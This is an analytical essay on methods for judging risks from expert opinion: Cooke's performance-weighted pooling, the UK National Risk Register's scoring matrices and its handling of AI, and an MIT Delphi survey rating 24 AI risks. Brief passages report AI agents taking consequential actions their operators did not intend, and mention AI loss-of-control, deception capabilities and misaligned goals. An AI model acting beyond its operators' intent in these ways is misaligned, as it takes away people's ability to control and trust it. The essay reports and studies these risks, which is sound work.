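An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. If the first expert in the table gave the wider ranges and the overconfident expert gave the narrower ones, their products are 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30 and 0.0018 × 1.15 ≈ 0.002, so in a panel of two the first expert gets 99.3% of the weight. Calibration nearly always dominates. Aspinall notes that with ten experts and twenty seeds, calibration scores can differ by a factor of more than 10,000, while information scores seldom differ by a factor of more than three.

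Finally, the analyst drops every expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off and combines the rest in a linear pool. In the "optimised" version, the analyst scores the pool on the seeds as if it were another expert, and chooses the cut-off that gives the pool the best score.

On Montserrat, the raw weights of the best and worst performers differed by 48,000 to 1. The software's calibration power setting can narrow such gaps by scoring experts as if there had been fewer seed questions. Halving the effective number in the example above raises the overconfident expert's calibration score from 0.002 to 0.06 and the first expert's from 0.55 to 0.79, so a 300-fold gap shrinks to 14-fold. Cutting it to about a third on Montserrat brought the ratio down to 27 to 1. Aspinall says that a narrower spread like this is often "more tolerable to the stakeholders". That may be a sensible way to keep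 a team together, but it also leaves the analyst free to choose a number that affects the answer, much like the extremizing factor.

A reparations claim after the first Gulf War, described in *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013), shows how much the weights can matter. Six experts estimated deaths in Kuwait, and their best estimates were 13, 32, 54, 110, 164 and 2,874. Equal weights gave 82 deaths, with a 90% range of 18 to 400. Performance weights gave 35, with a 90% range of 16 to 54, which excludes the best estimates of four of the six experts. Nobody knows the true number, so we can't tell which pooled estimate was better. The United Nations commission rejected the evidence as "not actual data".

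### Whether the weights improve the answers

The Montserrat committee did check its forecasts. It used the Brier skill score, which compares the Brier score of a forecast with that of a baseline:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the forecast}}{\text{Brier score of the baseline}}$$

A positive score means that the forecast beat the baseline. The forecasts did this in 84 of 110 cases, including 61 of the 75 about threats to life. (That is 81%, though Aspinall's slides and the 2015 chapter both give 83%.) This is encouraging, but the committee's own members did the scoring, and their baseline was an "uninformed" forecast. If that meant 50%, any forecast on the right side of 50% would have beaten it. They also didn't compare the weighted pool with a plain average of the same experts' forecasts, so we can learn little from the record about whether the test questions helped.

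Evidence on that has to come from other studies. Early comparisons scored the weighted pool and the equal-weight pool on the seed questions from a finished study, and usually found that the weighted pool did better. The decision analyst Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that this was circular, because the same questions had set the weights, and the weights were designed to maximise the score used to judge them. When Clemen left out one seed question at a time and tested the pool on it, the advantage was no longer clear.

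Cooke replied that leaving out one seed at a time biases the test against performance weights. If an expert got one question badly wrong, removing that question raises the expert's weight just when the pool is tested on it. A better test leaves out more than one seed at a time. With ten seeds, the analyst can set the weights using eight, test the pool on the other two, and repeat for all 45 possible splits.

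Abigail Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies carried out since 2006, using data that Cooke's *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (2016) documents. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies when tested on the seeds that had set the weights, and in 26 when tested on held-out seeds. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weighting winning 26 or more would be less than 1 in 1,000, so Clemen's point about reusing the seeds does not explain the whole advantage.

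The objection about the scoring rule has held up better. Colson and Cooke measured success by the product of calibration and information. On held-out seed questions, the weighted pools were somewhat less well calibrated than the equal-weight pools, but scored higher because they were about twice as informative. Whether this is an improvement depends on the decision. An engineer choosing a pump might reasonably accept slightly worse calibration for a much narrower range. For a possible catastrophe, a range that is too narrow is probably worse than one that is too wide.

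Calleo's study, published in October 2026, measures success differently, penalising each quantile according to how far and in which direction it misses. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts, some biased or overconfident, who answered 20 seed questions and then 40 new ones. Compared with equal weights, performance weights without an optimised cut-off reduced the average penalty by 13–19%. With the optimised cut-off, the results ranged from a 6% reduction to a 1% increase. Optimising had put nearly all the weight on one or two of the eight experts, so the pool lost most of the benefit of having a panel.

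The study gives reasonably good support for the simple version of performance weighting and good reason to distrust the optimised one. But its simulated experts had the same faults on the new questions as on the seed questions, so it shows that weighting works if skill carries over, without testing whether skill does carry over.

The chi-squared calculation also treats the seeds as independent, which was Calleo's main concern. Suppose ten seeds ask about terrorism in ten regions, and attacks surge everywhere in the same year. That one surprise may make a well-calibrated expert miss most of the answers in the same direction. In simulations with 30 strongly related seeds, 39% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only about 5% should have. In a real study of political violence, Calleo estimates that 21 seeds carried about as much information as 11 independent ones, though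 the figure depends on how one models the dependence. All 15 experts in that study had calibration scores below 0.001, but the optimised weighting still gave one of them 98% of the weight.

The simulated weights ended up on one or two experts even when the seeds were independent, so dependence was not the cause. Correcting for dependence made the scores more accurate as p-values but did not improve the pooled answers to new questions. The correction matters more when an organiser uses a score to declare someone a poor judge. Across 45 published studies, 75% of the 453 experts scored below 0.05. Even if the seeds in every study carried only as much information as half as many independent ones, about 53% would still score below 0.05, so most of these experts do seem to have been poorly calibrated.

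### Finding test questions for AI

In *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks*, Redondo, Ríos Insua and colleagues (2019) applied Cooke's method to a problem close to some AI risks, estimating the probability that a company would suffer a harmful cyberattack, directly or through a supplier. Because companies rarely release data on such attacks, they tested security experts on general questions, such as how many new types of ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) had appeared in the last year. They then averaged the experts' attack probabilities, using weights based on their answers to the test questions. One typical question asked for the chance of a harmful attack through hijacked devices when a scan of the company's network had found none.

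This design seems reasonable, but Redondo and colleagues did not test whether people who know the ransomware count are better at judging attack probabilities. Someone could know the count from reading last year's industry reports. A colleague who investigates break-ins but hasn't read the reports might still have a much better idea of how often a clean scan is wrong.

Organisers could make the test questions more relevant to AI risk by using results that exist but are not yet public. Experts could estimate how many of 50 hacking tasks a new model completed in a developer's tests, or what share of a company's staff clicked on AI-written phishing messages in a drill. Organisers could also ask about the next six months, for example what the best score on a named benchmark will be by a fixed date, since nobody could look up the answer. They would have to wait for the results, but they could collect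 the risk estimates at the start and weight them later.

Most such questions depend partly on how fast AI is improving. If progress speeds up unexpectedly, experts will underestimate benchmark scores, hacking results and adoption all at once, and the test will mostly have measured their opinion about the pace of progress. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent ones. Including questions that depend on other things, such as how quickly companies install security updates, would help.

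Like the Brier score, the test is also a poor check on very small probabilities. The lowest quantile experts usually give is 5%, so at best the test shows whether their 1-in-20 surprises happen about that often. Checking 0.1% quantiles would take thousands of seed questions, and the studies that Calleo reanalysed had between 7 and 21.

A more basic problem arises when all the experts share a mistaken assumption. Aspinall's slides include a panel on XMRV, a virus that some researchers had linked to chronic fatigue syndrome. The organisers tested the experts on 17 seed questions, dropped two for ambiguous wording, and asked how common the infection was. The weighted answer for the United States was 1 adult in 279, with a range from 1 in 12 to 1 in 305,500, and the group considered its estimates reasonable. Other laboratories then showed that the virus was a contaminant that had arisen in mouse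 experiments, and the journal *Science* retracted the original paper in December 2011. Even the lowest figure was too high, so better weights could not have corrected the estimate.

The Montserrat scientists also had to judge how likely an eruption 100 times as intense as the largest explosion so far was, though their island had no record of one in about 30,000 years. Eruptions of that size happen about once every 25 years among the world's roughly 1,500 volcanoes, or about once per 37,500 volcano-years, so the scientists could start from that rate and ask how their volcano differed. They also found out every year whether their more ordinary forecasts were right. Experts on AI catastrophe have no comparable set of other cases, and any feedback they get is on much smaller events.

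For AI, then, performance weights are easiest to justify on questions that resemble the seed questions, such as how often a given kind of attack succeeds. Weighting experts' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe is closer to guessing who has good judgement. An organiser who does so should leave out the optimised cut-off and publish the equal-weight result next to the weighted one.

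## The UK risk registers: rated risks and described risks

Unlike the scientists on Montserrat, who had one volcano to judge, a national government has to compare and prepare for risks as different as pandemics, floods, power cuts and terrorism. The UK compares them in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and releases a public version called the National Risk Register. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and covers 87 risks and 8 linked scenarios. Most have separate scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact. AI has no scores of its own, and the government describes it in words in a separate document.

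### How officials rate a risk

Each risk belongs to a government department or agency, which writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for it, meaning the worst version of the event that is still plausible. The department then estimates the chance of this scenario happening at least once within five years. For malicious acts such as cyberattacks, the period is two years because those threats change faster. Estimates for floods and accidents come from data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, analysts weigh the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets.

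The department also scores the scenario from 0 to 5 on seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international relations. It combines these into an overall impact score. The method chapter in the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) does not give the formula, but the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the overall score as driven by the most severe consequences. The likelihood bands are the same in both years, and the bands for deaths and costs come from the 2025 edition.

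| Score | Likelihood | Impact label | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge the scores by pointing out uncertainties and inconsistencies. The government hopes that the mix of people will prevent groupthink. Experts have a smaller role here than on Montserrat, because they criticise the department's figures instead of supplying their own. Nobody pools independent estimates or tests the experts, and readers of the public register can't see where panel members disagreed.

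Finally, officials plot the risk as a dot on a matrix, with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. They also rate their confidence in each score, and on the risk's own page they draw lines from the dot to show the uncertainty.

The pandemic scenario in the 2025 edition is a respiratory disease that makes half the population ill, or about 33.5 million people, while nothing the government does slows its spread. If 4% of those who fall ill need hospital care and 2.5% die, there would be 1.34 million hospital patients and about 840,000 deaths, far above the 1,000 deaths needed for an impact score of 5. The 2026 guide still assumes that up to half the population falls ill, and gives the scenario a likelihood score of 4, meaning a 5–25% chance within five years.

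That likelihood applies only to this scenario. A milder pandemic would be more likely and a worse one less likely, so the entry is a single point on the kind of curve that Kaplan and Garrick wanted in full. Relying on one scenario is risky for planners. Before 2023 the scenario was an influenza-like pandemic, but the pandemic that arrived in 2020 was caused by a coronavirus. The 2025 edition therefore lists variations, including a new coronavirus and a sexually transmitted infection. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, a review of the government's method, also recommends building scenarios to explore uncertainty.

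### How much one point can hide

The 2025 edition also has an entry for an outbreak of a new infectious disease that health workers contain. It involves up to 2,000 cases, up to 25% of them fatal, so at most 500 people die. The outbreak scores 4 for impact and the pandemic scores 5, although the pandemic could kill about 1,700 times as many people. The top band has no upper limit, so the one-point gap between 4 and 5 can represent almost any difference in impact.

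The bands also contain a value judgment, because they equate deaths with financial costs. Each step up the scale means about five times as many deaths but ten times the cost. At the bottom of band 2, nine deaths count the same as £10 million, or about £1.1 million per death. At the bottom of band 5, about 1,000 deaths count the same as £10 billion, or £10 million per death. It seems unlikely that anyone intended this ninefold increase.

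The two time periods cause a similar problem. Suppose a flood and a cyberattack each have a 2% chance of happening in any given year. The flood has a 9.6% chance over five years and scores 4, while the attack has a 4% chance over two years and scores 3. The government uses one scale so that readers can compare malicious and non-malicious risks directly, but a reader who does so would wrongly think the flood is more likely.

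Scores can also change a great deal even when the threat does not. The impact score for a failure of water infrastructure rose from 1 in 2025 to 5 in 2026, because further analysis indicated much larger effects on essential services. A four-point rise corresponds to a factor of 625 on the scale for deaths and 10,000 on the scale for costs. Unless the scenario also changed, one of the two scores must have been badly wrong. To its credit, the government published the correction and the reason for it.

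A single dot on the matrix can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. The 2026 matrix puts "digital resilience failure", a new entry based on the July 2024 worldwide IT outage, at 4 for both likelihood and impact. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the government's full range for this risk runs from 1% to over 25% for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact. If cost were the only harm, the expected loss could be from £1 million (1% of £100 million) to £2.5 billion or more (25% of £10 billion).

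### Averaging and multiplying scores

These scores are semi-quantitative ratings, and arithmetic on such labels can give very misleading results. Suppose each step on a five-point scale means ten times more harm, as it does for costs in the register, and three assessors rate a risk 1, 1 and 5. The average rating is 2.3. But the three ratings stand for 1, 1 and 10,000 units of harm, which average 3,334 units, and this corresponds to a rating of about 4.5:

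$$1 + \log_{10}\frac{1 + 1 + 10{,}000}{3} \approx 4.5$$

A rating of 2.3 would correspond to about 22 units, less than a hundredth of the average harm. On a scale like this, averaging the ratings amounts to taking the geometric mean of the harms. Choosing between averaging the ratings and averaging the harms is therefore much like choosing between the logarithmic and the linear pool, and the same arguments apply. People who average ratings often don't realise they are making this choice.

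The government itself averages scores in one case, when it groups risks such as attacks on infrastructure to protect sensitive information. It plots each group at the average of its members' scores. A group might contain one attack that is likely but minor (5 for likelihood, 1 for impact) and another that is very unlikely but catastrophic (1 for likelihood, 5 for impact). The group would then appear in the middle of the matrix as a moderate risk with a 1–5% chance, although neither attack fits that description.

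An average also can't show that at least one of a group of risks is more likely to occur than any particular one. Five independent attacks with a 3% chance each all score 3, so their average is 3, but the chance of at least one is 14%, which would score 4. In 2025 the government lowered the likelihood score for conventional attacks on infrastructure from 4 to 3. Readers of the public register can't tell whether all of these attacks became less likely or only some.

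Many organisations multiply the likelihood and impact scores to get a single "risk score", but the published register does not. If each step on either scale is a tenfold increase, a risk rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact has the same expected harm as one rated 3 for both. Multiplying the scores gives 5 and 9, so the second risk looks nearly twice as bad. Adding them would rank the two risks equally, because the scores are logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities.

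### Cox's case against matrices

The best-known criticism of risk matrices is Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which compares a matrix's rankings with expected loss, meaning probability times damage. In a two-by-two matrix where likelihood and impact run from 0 to 1 and "low" becomes "high" at 0.5, a risk with a likelihood and impact of 0.49 is low on both axes. A risk with a likelihood of 0.51 and an impact of 0.02 is high on one axis, so it ranks above the first. But its expected loss is 0.01, while the first risk's is 0.24, more than twenty times as large.

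Cox also shows that a matrix can do worse than random guessing. Suppose that severe events are rarer than mild ones, as they tend to be, and that likelihood and impact always add up to 0.75. Risks near the middle, such as 0.375 and 0.375, fall in the low-low cell with an expected loss of about 0.14. Risks towards either end, such as 0.6 and 0.15, get a higher rating because they are high on one axis, but their expected loss is only 0.09. Every risk with the higher rating on this matrix has a smaller expected loss than every risk with the lower rating, so a manager would do better by choosing between them at random.

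The register's matrix can produce the same kind of error. A 24% chance of losing £9 billion scores 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact, while a 26% chance of losing £1 billion scores 5 and 4. The second risk ranks higher, although its expected loss is about an eighth as large (£260 million against £2.16 billion).

### The defence, and some repairs

Officials use the register to decide which emergencies to plan for, not to divide a budget in proportion to expected loss. Many of the plans cover consequences that several risks share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, so it may not matter much whether a risk ranks tenth or fifteenth. A matrix also lets a flood engineer and a counter-terrorism officer compare risks on one page. And expected loss isn't the only reasonable standard, as Kaplan and Garrick argued. Cox's examples are still a problem for this defence, because the mistakes can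 be large and the reader can't spot them from the matrix.

One way to limit these problems is to define every level of a scale with numbers, because people interpret words differently. The 2025 edition labels a 5–25% chance "highly unlikely", while the 2026 guide calls the same score "High" for the pandemic. Both labels make sense, since a 10% chance of 840,000 deaths is unlikely and also alarmingly high, but readers need the percentages to see that the labels mean the same thing.

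Another fix is to use logarithmic scales, as the register does. Cox's "low" band runs from 0.5 down to zero, so two risks inside it can differ by any factor. When each likelihood band spans a factor of five and each cost band a factor of ten, a risk that scores at least as high as another on both axes must have at least a fiftieth of the other's expected cost. But this guarantee fails in the bottom likelihood band and the top impact band, which are open-ended. A 0.1% chance of 2,000 deaths and a 0.1% chance of 200 million deaths would share a cell. Most of the AI catastrophes that people worry about would fall in that corner of the matrix, where the scores are least informative.

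Another fix is to record a distribution over the levels, as in the MIT Delphi study of AI risks, where each expert spread 100 points over levels of severity. Suppose an assessor gives a failure a 90% chance of impact 1 and a 10% chance of impact 5. The most likely score is 1 and the average score is 1.4. But if each level means ten times more harm than the one below, the expected harm is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10,000 ≈ 1,001 units, which corresponds to a score of 4. The distribution records the small chance of disaster that a single score would leave out. The organiser still has to decide how much harm the top level stands for, and that choice largely determines the result.

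### Why AI has no score

The 2025 edition names AI among the UK's "chronic" risks, which are long-term challenges that erode the economy, national security or way of life. The register covers only "acute" risks, meaning distinct events that may need an emergency response. It last included chronic risks in 2020. In July 2025 the government published a separate assessment of chronic risks, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It names 26 risks, from climate change to skills shortages, and describes all of them except end-to-end encryption, whose analysis was still under review.

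The analysis does not score the likelihood or impact of AI or any other chronic risk. The stated reason is that the "systemic and enduring nature" of these risks makes traditional probabilistic assessment less effective. Officials instead reviewed the literature, ran workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect each other.

| | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One worst-case event | A trend with many effects, including biased decisions, lost jobs, fraud and cyberattacks |
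| Likelihood | 5–25% within five years | None |
| Impact | 5 out of 5 | None |
| Uncertainty | Confidence ratings and variations of the scenario | A list of open questions, such as how many jobs AI will displace |
| Links to other risks | Described in the text | A diagram, with links such as AI's possible use in designing bioweapons |
| Next review | Whenever the evidence or the risk changes | A new analysis before the end of this Parliament, possibly as late as 2029 |

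The analysis comes closest to a score in its wider map of risks, where each arrow is labelled "reinforcing" or "diminishing". The government also counts these links and finds, for example, that the dominance of a few technology companies affects 19 other risks and vulnerabilities. The counts help to show where one policy might reduce several risks, but they are a poor guide to severity, since a link to bioweapons counts the same as a link to electronic waste.

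The government's reason for leaving out scores is fairly convincing for gradual harms. It makes little sense to ask for the chance that bias or job losses will "happen at least once" in five years, because both are already happening to some degree. But these harms can still be scored. The government earlier asked departments for a reasonable worst-case scenario for every risk, in guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). For chronic risks, departments described an increase over a set period. A department could do the same for AI by rating, for example, the chance that fraud losses double within five years.

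The reason is weaker for sudden events. Climate change is also a chronic risk, but the register rates the heatwaves and floods that it makes worse. It could treat AI the same way, and the 2026 edition partly does so by requiring departments to show, at every update, how chronic risks, including AI, affect acute ones. According to Defence Online, the government also added seven new risks, including cyberattacks on water and police systems and interference in democratic processes. The guide still classes AI as chronic, and none of the new risks it names is a loss of control over AI.

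Treating AI as something that worsens other risks can hide large increases in those risks when the scores are this coarse. Even if the government knew that AI had quadrupled the chance of a cyberattack, from 6% to 24%, the score would stay at 4 and the matrix would look the same.

### Loss of control

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the Cabinet Office without saying yes or no. He pointed to the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, whose AI entry doesn't mention loss of control. He also said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own AI risk register, which covers risks to national security, defence, the economy and society and includes loss-of-control scenarios. He didn't say whether that register has scores, or who reviews it and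 how often.

In March, the science department's AI minister answered a question about what assessment the department had made of the risks from advanced AI. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress, and described the work of the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. He did not mention the department's risk register. So the government has assessed loss of control in some form, but outsiders can't check how it did so.

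Events since then have made it harder to class the risk as purely chronic. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament in September that in several incidents over the summer, AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators had not intended. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced preparations for serious incidents involving autonomous agents, which could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Such an incident fits the government's definition of an acute risk. The summer's events would also have been an obvious trigger for reviewing the AI entry, but the published analysis has no review triggers.

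The government could write a worst-case scenario for such an incident now. Its impact would be easier to score than its likelihood, because an AI agent that disabled a water company's control systems would do much the same harm as a cyberattack that disabled them, and the register already includes a rating for that attack. A reasonable range for the likelihood might cover four of the five bands. The register already has a wide range in its entry for a digital outage, and publishing one here would be more informative than leaving the risk off the matrix.

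Even a good rating would not tell the government what to do about a risk. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, the first being that it does not define acceptable harm or risk thresholds. Until the government sets a threshold, nobody can say whether scoring loss of control as a 4 rather than a 2 should change any decision.

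## The MIT Delphi study of 24 AI risks

A study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI, whereas the UK government uses outside experts to criticise its own risk scores. The study used the Delphi method, so the experts answered anonymously and could revise their answers over three rounds.

### Where the method comes from

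Delphi began at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In the early 1950s Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut US arms production by a given amount. The experts filled in five questionnaires, about a week apart, without discussing the question. Between rounds, Dalkey and Helmer passed on facts and arguments the experts had raised, without saying who had raised them. The first estimates ran from 50 bombs to 5,000, and the final ones from 167 to 360.

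Later Delphi studies kept the same rules. Anonymity discourages deference to senior colleagues and means that nobody has to defend a first answer out of pride. The feedback shares what each expert knows with the rest of the group. Some organisers now use modified versions, such as the IDEA protocol, which adds a discussion between two private rounds.

People have argued for decades about what the convergence means. The RAND experts may have learned from each other, or they may have moved towards the middle because it felt safer, and nobody could check the true number of bombs. Harold Sackman, also at RAND, argued in 1974 that Delphi produced agreement largely through pressure to conform. An earlier experiment supports this view. In a survey about goals for a school of education, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant told participants that the group had given a high rating to a goal it had actually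 rated low. In the next round, participants rated that goal well above average.

In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies that had compared the accuracy of Delphi with that of simply combining people's separate answers. Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. This is probably because people who know the answer tend to keep it, while people who are guessing move towards them. That only works if the more confident people also know more, which is hard to establish for AI catastrophes. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) still strongly recommended Delphi to AI developers, partly because it combines many viewpoints and lets people take part remotely and anonymously.

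### How the experts rated the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) took its 24 risks from an MIT database that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. The experts rated only risks within their expertise, so the panels ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

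For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, based on how likely they thought each level was within five years. The researchers described each level for ten areas of harm, and shortened descriptions for three of those areas appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
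| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. Every expert did the exercise twice, once assuming that governments and organisations would add no new measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and once assuming that they would make cost-effective efforts ("pragmatic mitigations").

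Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the group's ratings, along with other experts' comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. Such summaries save time but can influence which arguments people notice. One expert used most of a long comment to dispute a summary sentence reporting the view that AI systems have no goals of their own.

Delphi organisers often set a threshold at which they declare consensus. Saeri and colleagues set one for questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. Experts answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Consensus required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median and a minimum share to match it exactly (60% in the paper, but 50% in its supplement). Experts mostly judged the public and AI users to be the most vulnerable, and governments and developers of general-purpose AI to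 be the most responsible.

The researchers set no such threshold for severity, because the experts gave those answers as distributions. Suppose one expert gives 10 points to minor harm, 50 to substantial, 35 to severe and 5 to catastrophic, and another gives 25, 40, 10 and 25. The second expert thinks a catastrophe five times as likely as the first does. Yet both think substantial harm the most likely, and both have an average severity of 3.35, so a test that compared only the most likely level or the average would show perfect agreement. The researchers therefore published the mean of the experts' distributions, which is a linear pool with equal weights.

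### The results

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a mean probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Experts | Catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | With mitigations | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% | 3.49 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% | 3.49 |
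| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% | 3.47 |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% | 3.49 |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% | 3.44 |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own conflicting goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm, and "competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) were the other two of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations.

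The researchers calculated the intervals by bootstrapping: they repeatedly drew a new panel at random from the experts' answers and recalculated the mean. The intervals show how much the mean depends on which experts took part. A mistake shared by all the experts would not widen the intervals.

The intervals also give a rough idea of how much the experts disagreed. With 120 experts, an interval of 16.9–26.4% implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. That is larger than the mean, so a few very high answers probably pulled the mean above the median. Saeri and colleagues report that, on severity, the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

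The ranking by average severity is less informative. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the calculation with an example in which the five levels get 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points:

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

This ranking has the same problem as averaging scores in a risk register. Four of the top five risks are within 0.02 points of each other. AI misalignment, meaning AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, is not in the top five, but its estimated probability of catastrophe under business as usual was about 17%, well above the figure for false information. A government that mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes should rank the risks by their probability of catastrophe.

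The researchers didn't ask for a joint probability, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against calculating one because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but if the risks overlapped completely, the combined chance would be no higher than that of the most likely risk, 21.5%.

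The public presentation makes stronger claims than the paper's footnotes. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* states that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The frameworks the paper cites for this are for dams, where engineers estimate the chance of a physical failure. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief and use 10% only as a reference level, and a small change in the scale's wording could move some risks across it. Even if the experts' figures were ten times too high, a 1–2% chance of a million deaths within five years would still be far above what dam regulators accept, although many of the experts may have had a smaller catastrophe in mind.

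### What counted as a catastrophe

A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, even if nobody died. Single hurricanes have caused that much damage in the United States. Read literally, the top level of the scale equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. One level down, it equates 100 deaths with $100 million, or $1 million per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million.

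The instruction to use the highest level makes this more important, because a risk can reach the top level through any one kind of harm. If each of the ten areas had an independent 2% chance of catastrophic harm, the chance of catastrophic harm in at least one would be about 18%.

The question also didn't specify whether the loss had to come from one event or could build up over five years. Several comments in the study's supplement use a threshold of $20 billion a year, presumably because that adds up to $100 billion over five years. One comment claims that AI-enabled scams already cost more than this, and another claims the same about cyberattacks. On this reading, the catastrophe is already under way and the sensible answer is close to 100%. If one expert in ten answered 100% and the others averaged 12%, the mean would be about 21%. The comments are anonymous, so nobody outside the research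 team can tell how many experts read the scale this way.

The scale had no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The "catastrophic" level first started at $10 billion, but six experts in a pilot test found this too low, partly because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion, left the top of "severe" at $10 billion, and decided that a sixth level would make the survey too demanding. One expert asked in a comment which level to choose for a loss between the two. Extending "severe" to $100 billion would have closed the gap without adding a level.

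Experts also had to guess whether to count gross or net harm. One pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would be catastrophic on this scale even if society gained overall. Another described a measure of kidney function that works less well for some groups of patients, who miss out on transplants as a result. This expert asked what alternative the measure should be compared with. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), wondered how much the answers would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they barely changed, AI might simply have become associated with dangers that existed anyway.

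### Who answered

The researchers found experts through a database, referrals, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. They invited 826 people from the database and referrals, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. That leaves roughly 110 from the form and professional networks, where the response rate is unknown. Applicants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. People who think AI risks are exaggerated seem less likely to have such a background or to volunteer for three rounds of questions about those risks.

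Saeri and colleagues concede that their experts may be more worried than average, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting panels have given much lower probabilities, though for worse catastrophes. The researchers chose specialists because generalists would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, even if the probabilities are too high.

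However, each risk had a different panel, so its rank depends partly on how worried its own specialists are. With mitigations, environmental harm tied for first place at 12%, based on at most 34 people. Anyone with the study's public data could check whether the differences between panels affected the ranking by comparing risks using only the experts who rated both. A separate question gives some idea of the whole panel's view, because all 272 experts could pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 26.8%. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have got 12.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this list but twentieth by severity.

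### Mitigations that nobody defined

The researchers kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would anchor the experts' answers. As a result, one expert may have imagined voluntary safety tests and another a strict licensing system. An expert on overreliance objected to the term "cost-effective" and argued that AI, like nuclear power, needs safety measures regardless of cost. For misinformation, another expert doubted that any amount of money could keep losses below the catastrophic level.

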